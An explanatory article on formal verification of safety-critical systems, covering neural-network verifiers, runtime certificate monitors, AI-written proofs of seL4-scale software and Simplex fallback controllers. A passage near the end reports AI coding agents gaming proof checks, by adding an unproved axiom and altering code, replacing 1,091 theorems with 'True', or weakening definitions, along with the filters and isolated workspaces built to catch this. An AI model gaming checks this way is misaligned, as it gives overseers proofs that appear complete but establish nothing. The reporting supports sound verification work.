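Engineers most often verify networks of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once a tool has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming quickly determines whether any input that produces this pattern breaks the specification. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰.

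Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks its specification is NP-complete. A proposed pattern of on and off units is easy to check, but a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve many notoriously hard problems. One of these is finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", which is simple to write as a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such unit per clause, so a total of zero means that every clause holds. Further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. Finding a permitted input with a total of zero therefore solves the original problem.

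In practice, tools avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds. If the permitted inputs can only make z positive, the unit is always on and needs no case split. If the unit could be on or off, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. For example, a network might compute y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, with the specification y ≤ 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, which proves only that y ≤ 2. But the first unit's output is also at most (x + 1)/2, and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels the x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the specification without a case split.

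When the linear bounds are too loose to prove the specification, the tool uses branch-and-bound. It picks one undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, and recalculates the bounds in each. It discards every branch in which the bounds now prove the specification and splits the others again. Discarding one branch can eliminate a huge number of on/off combinations, and a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. The method still takes exponential time when the bounds stay loose.

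### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to choose its turn advisories. Each has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. One required property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten such properties with Reluplex, a solver that extended linear programming to ReLU units and delayed splitting them into cases for as long as possible. The attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

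The same properties are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in about two seconds. Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, by a proof or a counterexample. It combines bound calculation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Its results varied widely between groups of problems:

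| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Number | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most units can't switch between on and off. The vision transformers are tiny, but they multiply their internal values together, and linear bounds on products are loose. The overall rate of 94% also depends on the mix of problems, since the entrants voted on which groups to include and the designers of several groups removed the easiest cases.

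The second-place tool, vibecheck, settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the programming tool Claude Code. AI has therefore made good verifiers much less work to write, but vibecheck had trouble with the same kinds of network as its rivals, including the transformers.

The answers are somewhat less trustworthy than those of hardware model checkers, because the competition does not yet require a certificate when a tool reports that a property holds. The organisers can catch a false proof if somebody produces a counterexample. For instance, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, although α,β-CROWN could confirm only 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and a mistake here would probably go unnoticed because the designers had filtered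 out most of the properties with counterexamples.

A proof about one advisory also does not show that two aircraft stay apart over the following minute. Proving that requires a single model of the network and the physical system it controls, and results so far are for small systems. In one group of competition problems, tools have to determine whether a neural controller keeps a quadrotor stable. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, has six variables, and is represented by a small network trained to imitate its motion. The combined model has 275 parameters, and two tools settled all 80 questions about it. Those proofs apply to the imitation, so someone still has to show how closely it matches the equations of motion.

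### Controllers that see through a camera

The same tools can check networks that take images as input, such as VGG16, but engineers have only been able to specify very narrow properties, which limits what the tools can verify about a car's camera system. The usual specification starts with a photograph that a person has labelled and requires the network to keep giving that label if each pixel changes slightly, often by 1/255 of its range. Another group of problems in the competition uses small camera movements instead, for example of 0.01 millimetres. The best tools settled 99 of 100, but a car at motorway speed covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second, so its next photograph will lie far outside the region that the proof covers.

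Engineers want to prove that the car brakes whenever the image shows a pedestrian in its path, but nobody can write down which images those are. As Zheng and colleagues point out, safety requirements concern objects and their positions, whereas the network receives pixels. ACAS Xu's five inputs are physical quantities, so "straight ahead and approaching" translates into a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to do the same for a pedestrian in pixels, and a collection of labelled photographs would define the condition only for those photographs. A second network could supply the definition, but the proof would then establish only that the two networks agree, and both might make the same mistakes.

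A partial solution to this is to generate the images with another network. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a generator that takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the scene, and produces a picture the camera might take. The generator and the controller together form one network with four inputs, so specifications can refer to the aircraft's actual position. Nine tools in the 2026 competition settled all 60 questions about this network. The proofs hold for every picture the generator can produce, but they do not establish that pictures from a real camera, for example on a wet taxiway, are among them.

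### Checking a learned certificate as the plant moves

When the state consists of measured quantities such as position and speed, engineers can at least state what they want to prove. One approach is to train a second network, called a neural certificate, along with the controller. The certificate assigns a number B(x) to each state x. B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the controlled system must never move from a state where B(x) ≥ 0 to one where B(x) < 0. The states with B(x) ≥ 0 then form an invariant. Such a B is called a barrier function, which engineers also use to correct a controller's actions. Training does not guarantee that B has these properties everywhere, so engineers have to verify them.

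Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) argue in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that checking the whole state space in advance wastes most of the effort, because the plant will visit only a small part of it. If a check needs 100 points along each axis, covering the state space of a plant with six variables takes 10¹² points, while a single path through it takes about 100. Nobody knows the path in advance, but the region the plant could reach within the next few seconds is small.

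The monitor checks the certificate B while the plant runs. At each step, it calculates a region containing every state the plant could reach within a fixed horizon, using only the limits on the controller's outputs. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check ends for that step. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the boundary where B(x) = 0. A ReLU certificate is linear within each pattern of on and off units, so the monitor can check the boundary one linear piece at a time, moving to neighbouring pieces whose patterns differ in one unit. If a piece fails the check, the monitor triggers a fallback.

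Each check must allow for the plant's movement during the calculation. If measurements arrive every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. The extra 2ε covers the interval in which the check runs and the following one, when its result is still in use because the next check hasn't finished. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu prove that, under these conditions, a positive verdict always guarantees that the certificate holds for at least the next h seconds.

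The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier, run in advance, proved a certificate with two layers of eight units in 50 seconds and one with four layers of eight units in 253 seconds. It failed to prove one with eight layers of 16 units within two hours. The monitor found violations in that certificate during simulated flights, and its checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

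The monitor raised many more warnings when it looked further ahead. For a 16-layer certificate that the conventional verifier had shown to be faulty, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 flights with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. Some of the additional warnings may have been unnecessary, since a faulty certificate can still be correct everywhere the satellite goes. A short horizon avoids such interruptions but leaves the fallback less time to act.

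The speed measurements do not quite establish the guarantee, because the proof holds only if every check finishes on time, and the measurements are averages. The slowest checks are likely to come when the satellite is close to the boundary and many linear pieces lie within reach, which is also when a late answer would do the most harm. Even a prompt warning helps only if the fallback can still keep the plant safe from its current state, which the monitor's design assumes.

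## Theorem proving for whole systems: the cost by hand and with AI

A neural controller depends on a lot of ordinary software. An operating system schedules it, a compiler produces its machine code, and other programs read the sensors and send commands to the brakes. A bug in any of these can make the vehicle crash even if the network's commands are good. This software is easier to specify than the network, and theorem proving can verify it without listing its states. Until 2026, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs.

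### Proving one small function

Suppose the car keeps its last ten distance readings, one second's worth. The code stores them in an array `a` with places 0 to 9, and an index `i` marks the oldest reading. When a new reading `x` arrives, a function called `record` overwrites the oldest one and moves the index along:

```
a[i] = x;
i = i + 1;
if (i == 10) i = 0;
```

The proof begins with an abstract specification, which describes what the function does but not how. Here the abstract state is a list of ten readings, oldest first, with no array or index. Recording x removes the first reading and adds x at the end.

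The next step is refinement, which connects the specification to the code. The engineer first defines which list the array represents. Item k of the list, for k from 0 to 9, is a[(i + k) mod 10], where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. The engineer must then prove that if the array represents some list before `record` runs, it afterwards represents the list that the specification requires.

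Proving this claim requires the invariant that i is always between 0 and 9. If i were 12, the first line would write outside the array, perhaps over a setting for the brakes, and the third line would not reset i. The function preserves the invariant because it adds one to i and resets i to 0 when it reaches 10.

Two lemmas complete the argument. The first is that the last two lines change i to (i + 1) mod 10. The second is that the nine places after i, wrapping from 9 to 0, all differ from i, so the first line doesn't change them. Items 0 to 8 of the new list are therefore items 1 to 9 of the old one. Item 9 of the new list is in place (i + 10) mod 10, which is the old i, and that place now holds x.

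A proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean requires much more detail. Somebody has to prove that the addition cannot overflow and that the array does not share memory with other data, and the proof checker then checks every inference. (Lean's checker is called a kernel, but from here on "kernel" means the core of an operating system.) Three lines of code can easily need dozens of lines of proof. In return, anyone proving something about a program that calls `record` can reason about the list and ignore the array.

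### What seL4 and CompCert cost

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything on the computer. A microkernel reduces this risk by keeping only the most basic functions and moving the rest, such as device drivers, into ordinary programs. The best-known verified example is seL4, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Its developers, who describe the proof in *seL4*, wrote an abstract specification of every operation and a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which served as a second, more detailed specification. They proved in the theorem prover Isabelle that the C code always follows the abstract specification. The kernel therefore never writes outside an array, never uses an invalid pointer (a stored memory address) and finishes every call. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the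 start-up code were correct.

The seL4 proof ran to some 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each line of C. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) cites the developers' own paper for the effort, which was about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof itself and the rest into frameworks and tools. Press reports sometimes misreport the total as 20 calendar years. Over the full 20 person-years, the rate was roughly 435 lines of C per person-year. At that rate, a million-line controller would take about 2,300 person-years, even if each line were no harder to verify than a line of seL4.

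CompCert, a compiler for C, took less work. Its specification is unusually clear, because the compiled program should behave only in ways that the source program allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and took about three person-years over five years.

### Why effort grows faster than code

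The array was easy to verify because only one function changed it. Suppose the car's diagnostic program can also change i. The proof of `record` assumes that i is between 0 and 9, so someone now has to prove that the diagnostic program keeps i in that range. The same applies to any code that might write to i through a pointer.

Kernels contain a lot of shared data like this. seL4's scheduler keeps the programs waiting to run in lists, where each entry points to the entries before and after it. One invariant requires every backward pointer to lead to the right entry. The seL4 developers explain that such invariants take a lot of work to prove because the proof has to cover the whole kernel, including functions that have nothing to do with the lists, since any of them might overwrite a pointer. They proved about 80 invariants specific to seL4.

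In the worst case, every function has to preserve every invariant, so a program with 10 functions and 10 invariants needs 100 proofs. A program ten times as large, with 100 of each, needs 10,000.

Engineers can't always avoid these dependencies, because some of them make the code fast. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing else refers to that block. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel keeps a tree of records of access rights and compares a few pointers in it. That test is valid only because a set of invariants ties the tree to every object in memory.

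Changes take a lot of work for the same reason. Letting the owner choose how many readings the car keeps changes a line or two of code, but it also changes the definition of the list, the invariant and both lemmas, and someone has to revisit every proof that relied on them. The seL4 team limited the problem by designing the kernel for verification. The verified version ran on a single processor and, while kernel code was running, mostly ignored interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current task.

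Separation logic, a method for reasoning about memory, removes many of these obligations. Each function's specification lists the memory that the function owns, and the logic's rules guarantee that it changes nothing else. A proof about `record` then also shows that calling it leaves the scheduling lists unchanged. Data that several functions share still needs an invariant, but only those functions must preserve it. People or AI agents can also verify different functions in parallel, because the proof of one function relies on the specifications of the functions it calls, not on their code.

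### An operating system in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports the closest modern counterpart to seL4, a verification of xv6. xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching that wasn't designed for verification, and its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Unlike seL4, xv6 has its file system and device drivers inside the kernel, runs on several processor cores at once, and accepts interrupts while kernel code is running. The proof is about the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produces, so it doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. It uses the official machine-readable description of RISC-V, an open processor design, and the researchers' own models of the memory and devices.

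Copies of Claude Code wrote the proofs. The researchers decided on the overall method, designed many of the specifications and sent 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. The project, including the framework for reasoning about the processor, took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, plus the cost of renting several large cloud machines. Subscriptions have a flat price, and the agents processed 174 billion tokens (word fragments) of input, so paying by the token would probably have cost much more.

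One consequence of the proof is that if a user types "echo hello world" at the console, the system can only print "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages. To establish this, the proof has to cover every way eight cores can interleave their steps, a power cut at any moment, and the programs that read and carry out the command. If the user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox, which restricts what the program can do, the proof still guarantees that the kernel stays intact, but it no longer limits what appears on the console until the machine restarts.

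The theorem does not cover liveness, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 and saw it print, but they have not proved that it always will. The theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets. The kernel still stops on purpose when it runs out of certain internal resources, which would be a serious failure in a car.

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. One of the kernel bugs involved two routines that could send characters to the console, one for ordinary programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each checked that the hardware's queue had room and then added a character, but they used different locks (a lock lets only one core at a time run a piece of code). If the queue had one free place, both routines could find room and add a character. The agents had proved each routine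 correct by itself. The error appeared only when they combined the proofs, because each proof assumed that its routine had sole ownership of the queue.

Even if both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent little more than half a person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. Part of the difference is that the seL4 team had to invent methods that later teams could learn from, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from Iris, an established version of separation logic. Kaashoek also co-wrote xv6.

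Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, gives a better measure of what AI itself saved. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of the programming language Move, which rejects programs with unsafe references to data. The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. By that estimate, AI made the work four or five times faster, and newer models are stronger.

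### A JavaScript engine, a compiler and Signal's encryption

Other projects reached a similar scale in the autumn of 2026. In four weeks, Ebner, working alone with Claude Opus 5.5, produced a small JavaScript engine and a proof that it never crashes, whatever program it receives. The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which turns a web page's program into machine code while the program runs. Attackers often break into browsers through mistakes in these compilers, because they can choose the program being compiled. The proof covers all the machine code the engine could ever generate, but it does not show that the engine computes the right answers. Ebner contributed 182 prompts, 68 of which only praised the work and asked Claude to continue.

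Wang and colleagues used AI agents, directed by one expert, to move the core of CompCert, which had grown to about 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The two proof assistants differ enough that the agents had to reconstruct the 4,908 proofs. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction. The definitions and theorems already existed in Rocq, so the expert rarely needed to tell the agents what to prove.

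Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify libsignal, a library that more than a billion people rely on and that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Researchers and language models first translated Signal's security goals, such as keeping messages protected before and after a temporary break-in to a phone, into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs, and other agents picked out the one per cent of the code that people should look at again.

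According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proof has two layers. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the protocol's mathematics, and another 5.3 million show, instruction by instruction, that the compiled library meets its specifications. The total of 6.5 million lines is four times the length of the xv6 proof. People still have to trust the specifications and the description of the machine, which Libnanews puts at about 26,000 lines. The proof also assumes that the basic encryption functions meet their stated contracts, and it does not cover the rest of the Signal app.

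The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. To check that the specifications could detect a real problem, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the library, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) adds that Google would not say what the work cost, and that the researchers acknowledged that earlier proofs about smaller parts of Signal's code had given them a head start.

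Cryptography suits theorem proving because published standards often define exactly what an algorithm must compute. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies Rust code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Engineers turn the standard into a formal specification, and a tool called Aeneas turns the Rust code into a model. The engineers then use Lean, with help from AI agents, to prove that the model matches the specification.

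### Longer proofs, less reading

The new proofs are much longer than the old ones in relation to the code:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | about 200,000 | 23 | about 20 person-years, including tools |
| JavaScript engine | 6,476 | 485,000 | 75 | 29 days, one researcher |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days, two researchers |

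These ratios are a poor measure of difficulty. The two newer proofs are about machine code, which takes many more steps to analyse than C. Ebner also did much of the work twice, for two types of processor. Tools generated about a fifth of the lines in the xv6 proof, including a copy of the kernel's bytes. The xv6 agents also spelled out steps that a person would leave to an automatic search, because the checker processes explicit proofs faster. When an agent later moved the whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, the proof became about half as long.

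People don't have to read most of these lines, since the checker has verified them, but they do have to read the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. For the xv6 console theorem, Kaashoek and Zeldovich count 4,627 lines of such definitions, plus about 21,000 in the processor model. That is a lot of technical reading, but an expert could finish it, while nobody could read all 1.6 million lines.

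### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof about machine code applies to one exact file. If a programmer adds one line to xv6, the compiler may move most of the functions to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an old address fails. Repairing the proofs by hand would have made the approach impractical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made 26 updates to xv6 during the project. For the 25 whose times they could reconstruct, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Together these 25 updates used 1.8% of the agents' running time.

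The slowest update took 12.2 hours. In that case the programmers had added a check to the source code, which changed the specification as well as the addresses. With agents, maintenance thus takes very little work when the code moves but does the same thing as before. Changes in behaviour still take longer, although half a day is short compared with maintenance in the seL4 era.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent could improve a verified program and repair its proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time on each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert, an optimising compiler, and asked it to make the compiled programs run faster. In Lean, it completed 106 variants with full correctness proofs, and the best one produced programs that ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert. In Rocq, it completed 40, and the gain was 2.3%. Each version had only one trial,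 so the difference may be due more to luck or file organisation than to Lean.

### What remained slow

The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications, which state what to prove. Tom's Hardware quotes the team as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Pre-QED* that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. They want agents to help with that step too, by extracting rules of use from a library's code and documentation, such as the order in which a program may call the library's functions. However, rules taken from faulty code may describe the fault as correct behaviour.

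The xv6 agents were poor at choosing abstractions. They wrote every file system specification in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. The agents made progress again after the two researchers made them define files and directories as abstract objects and write the specifications in those terms.

Several times, an agent produced lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal. Asked to prove that no user program can harm the kernel, one agent began stating theorems about every instruction such a program might run and everything its memory might contain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich stopped these runs, discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the problems needed three attempts. They partly blame themselves, because in each case they had not fully understood the problem when they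 set it.

Redesigning an invariant was slow even when the agents made no mistakes. Strengthening one system call's guarantee could affect many files, and the next failed proof often showed that the guarantee was still too weak. The console theorem took many such rounds of about an hour each. Reviewing the design first helped a great deal. One agent spent about two days revising its plan for the buffer cache, the part of the kernel that holds copies of disk blocks in memory. The researchers then had two other agents criticise the plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proofs in two hours.

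Ebner's project had a similar setback. The agent began without separation logic, and Ebner noticed only on the fifth day, when the proofs were taking much longer than those for xv6. By then the agent had written about 28,000 lines that it had to convert.

Agents can also finish a proof that does not establish what people wanted. One xv6 agent was supposed to verify the function that allocates a record for a new file, but did not recognise that the function had a bug. To get past the difficulty, it changed the code and added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes a system for proofs about the timing of real-time software, lists other shortcuts, such as altering the theorem or weakening a definition. The system therefore runs the agent in an isolated workspace where it can read the definition libraries but can't change them, and afterwards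 checks that the theorem has not changed. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), most systems that evaluate machine-written proofs now filter for such shortcuts.

Filters can find a new axiom or an altered theorem, but they can't detect that the original theorem is too weak. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the remaining tasks were complete, expecting a yes. It replied that the theorem about surviving power cuts was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time, so it did not cover restarting with the data the disk held when the power failed. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read to the end.

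The CompCert project had the same problem on a larger scale. When agents first translated its theorems into Lean, they replaced 1,091 of them with the bare statement "True", which has a one-word proof. The files still compiled. Wang and colleagues caught the error because they had other agents compare every translated statement with the Rocq original before the main proof work began. A new system has no original to compare with, so its developers need other tests, such as the one the DeepMind team ran by putting two old bugs back into Signal's library.

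### Is whole-system proof becoming routine?

There is a good case that AI has greatly reduced the work of proving whole systems correct. Four groups reported results of this size within about three months, and one of them was a single researcher. Three of the four used commercially available coding agents. Work comparable to seL4 and CompCert, which took specialists years, has now been done in weeks. Because xv6 was an existing system with the usual shortcuts and oversights, the success there suggests that developers no longer have to design software around its proof. An attempt now takes so little effort that Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes had agents try to prove specifications they expected to fail, just to find the gaps.

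But these programs are all favourable cases. Decades of documentation describe how a Unix-like system should behave, CompCert came with its theorems, and "never crashes" is a specification that fits any program. Signal's designers had published what their protocol was meant to guarantee. Ebner's engine lacks many JavaScript features, and its just-in-time compiler has no optimising stage, which is where most bugs in commercial just-in-time compilers occur. The projects were also led by experts who could tell when an agent had chosen a bad approach. Any failed attempts are less likely to appear in print. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind as saying there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

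The results are also little help in estimating how the cost grows with size, because the three programs in the table above all have between 6,000 and 9,000 lines. A million-line controller is about 150 times as long as xv6. If the cost grew in proportion to length, the subscriptions would cost around $450,000, far less than the cost of writing a million lines of code. If it grew with the square of the length, as in the worst case for shared invariants, they would cost nearly $70 million. The actual cost would depend largely on how cleanly the program divides into parts that share little data.

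Specifications may be harder to scale than proofs. No standard defines the correct behaviour of a million-line driving program, and many of its rules of thumb exist only because they worked in tests. Its developers could still prove general properties, such as that the software never crashes or writes outside its own memory. Those proofs would rule out a large class of bugs, but the program could still make a driving decision that causes a collision.

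## Switching to a verified fallback controller

The Simplex architecture can prevent collisions caused by bad driving decisions without requiring anyone to define good driving. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, originally so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running machine. It has an unverified controller, a fallback controller, and a rule that the monitor applies at regular intervals to decide which controller operates the machine.

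Sha's group demonstrated the design with Telelab, an online laboratory built around a real inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting its balance. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, users could upload a new controller over the web while the pendulum was running, even one with deliberate bugs. Telelab detected when control got worse and took over before the pendulum fell.

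In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow sorting routine correct but can't prove a fast one. The fast routine runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change any. The program then checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast routine takes too long, the slow routine sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast routine does.

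A car's monitor can't check commands this way, because nobody can define the correct acceleration at every moment. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. If the fallback could still keep the car safe from that state, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can handle. Long service is weaker evidence than a proof, but the design shows how a well-understood controller can limit the risk of a new one.

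### Sha's argument for a simple core

Engineers could instead write several complete controllers and let them vote. Sha's 2001 article compares the two approaches, starting from three assumptions: complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, gives a formula that fits the first two:

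reliability = e^(−kCt/E)

Reliability here is the probability that the software works without failure for a time t. C is the software's complexity, E is the development effort, and k is a constant.

Suppose a single team with the whole budget would write a controller that has a 90% chance of completing a mission. If three teams split the budget equally, the exponent triples and each version's chance falls to 0.9³, or about 73%. If the versions vote and two working ones are enough, the chance of success is 3 × 0.73² − 2 × 0.73³, or about 82%, which is still lower than the single version's 90%.

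In this model, voting is more reliable than a single version once that version would be more than about 96% reliable. At 99%, voting cuts the chance of failure from 1% to about 0.3%. Safety-critical software should be in this range, so the formula alone is not a strong argument against voting. However, the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Foo points out that no method can ensure this, and that the aviation software guideline DO-178B discourages the practice.

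A simple fallback does better under the formula. Suppose the main controller would be 90% reliable with the whole budget, and the fallback has a hundredth of its complexity and gets a tenth of the budget. The fallback's exponent is then a tenth as large, which makes it about 99% reliable. The main controller, with the remaining nine tenths of the budget, drops only to 89%. If engineers formally verify the fallback and use it unchanged, Sha counts its remaining complexity as zero, and the formula gives a reliability of 100%.

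This is only an illustration, because the formula is an assumption that nobody has confirmed by measurement. AI-written proofs have also made effort less scarce than in 2001. But they make the fallback easier to verify too, and "stop the car" is still much easier to specify than "drive well". According to the course slides, power steering follows the same logic. A mechanical link lets the driver steer if the power fails, and the complex part only makes steering easier.

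### The recoverable set

A reliable fallback is useful only if it takes over in time. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If the plant is in R and the fallback is in control, the plant stays in R.

Any smaller set with both properties is also safe to use, but the monitor will then intervene earlier than necessary.

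The monitor allows an action only if every state the action can lead to, up to and including the next check, lies in R. Otherwise the fallback takes control until the next check. The monitor has to account for every possible state because a gust of wind or a patch of gravel can make the same action lead to different states.

The guarantee follows by induction, as it did for the car. The plant starts in R. If it is in R at one check, it stays there up to and including the next, either because the rule ensures this for any action the monitor allows or because the fallback has the second property. The proof holds for any unverified controller, but only if the plant starts in R. If engineers switch the guard on when the car is ten metres from the lorry at motorway speed, the guard can't prevent a crash.

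Checking only whether the next state is safe would not work. For example, a car might approach a lorry at a steady 20 metres per second, with a monitor that checks ten times a second and refuses only actions that would cause a collision before the next check. The monitor would first refuse an action when the lorry is two metres away. With brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it would still hit the lorry at 19.4 metres per second. The set of collision-free states has the first property of R but not the second.

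An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and gives insulin to lower it. Phan and colleagues point out that the device cannot counteract an excessive dose, so its fallback can only switch off the pump. The monitor therefore has to refuse an excessive dose while the patient's blood sugar is still normal.

### How much distance the car needs

The car's recoverable set R is simple enough to work out by hand. A car at speed v with braking deceleration B stops after v²/(2B) metres, so R is the set of states with d ≥ v²/(2B). Here d is the distance to a point just short of the lorry, so d = 0 is not yet a collision.

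The monitor checks only every T seconds, and the worst the controller can do in that time is accelerate at the car's maximum, A. The car then covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT. To be able to stop after that, it needs

d ≥ (vT + AT²/2) + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

Any other action leaves the car slower and further from the lorry at every moment, so when this condition holds, the monitor can allow whatever the controller proposes. A theorem prover can check the derivation, but the result is only as reliable as the value of B. With v = 20 m/s, A = 3 m/s² and B = 6 m/s², the threshold is 36.4 metres if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 65.6 metres if it checks every second. Braking from 20 m/s accounts for 33.3 metres of each threshold, and the rest allows for the delay before the next check.

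The monitor can be less cautious if it takes the proposed action into account. Replacing A with the proposed acceleration gives these thresholds:

| Proposed acceleration | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² (full acceleration) | 36.4 m | 65.6 m |
| 0 (steady speed) | 35.3 m | 53.3 m |
| −3 m/s² (half braking) | 34.3 m | 42.6 m |
| −6 m/s² (full braking) | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |

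Phan and colleagues describe both approaches. The monitor can shrink R by the most that the state could change in one step, which takes almost no computation, or it can simulate the proposed action. The choice hardly matters when checks are frequent, but with one check a second, a car travelling at a steady speed must start braking at 66 metres if the monitor shrinks R and at 53 metres if it simulates the action.

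### Calculating the set for other machines

Few machines have a recoverable set that can be written in one line. For a linear plant, Sha used a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control. Once V is below some value c, it stays below c, so the plant can't leave the region where V ≤ c. With a linear fallback, V can be a sum of squares and products of the state variables, which makes this region an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). According to Foo, standard optimisation software finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the plant's limits, and the surface of that ellipsoid becomes the switching boundary.

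Hobbs and colleagues work through an example with two variables, a weight on a spring with friction. The weight's position x and speed y must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xy + 1.1y²

which falls at a rate of 0.2x² + 2y². The region where V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. It leaves out some states that are perfectly safe. If the weight is at its leftmost limit and moving inwards at the maximum speed, for example, friction and the spring keep it within the limits from then on, but V is 2.1. A monitor that uses the ellipse would intervene for no reason.

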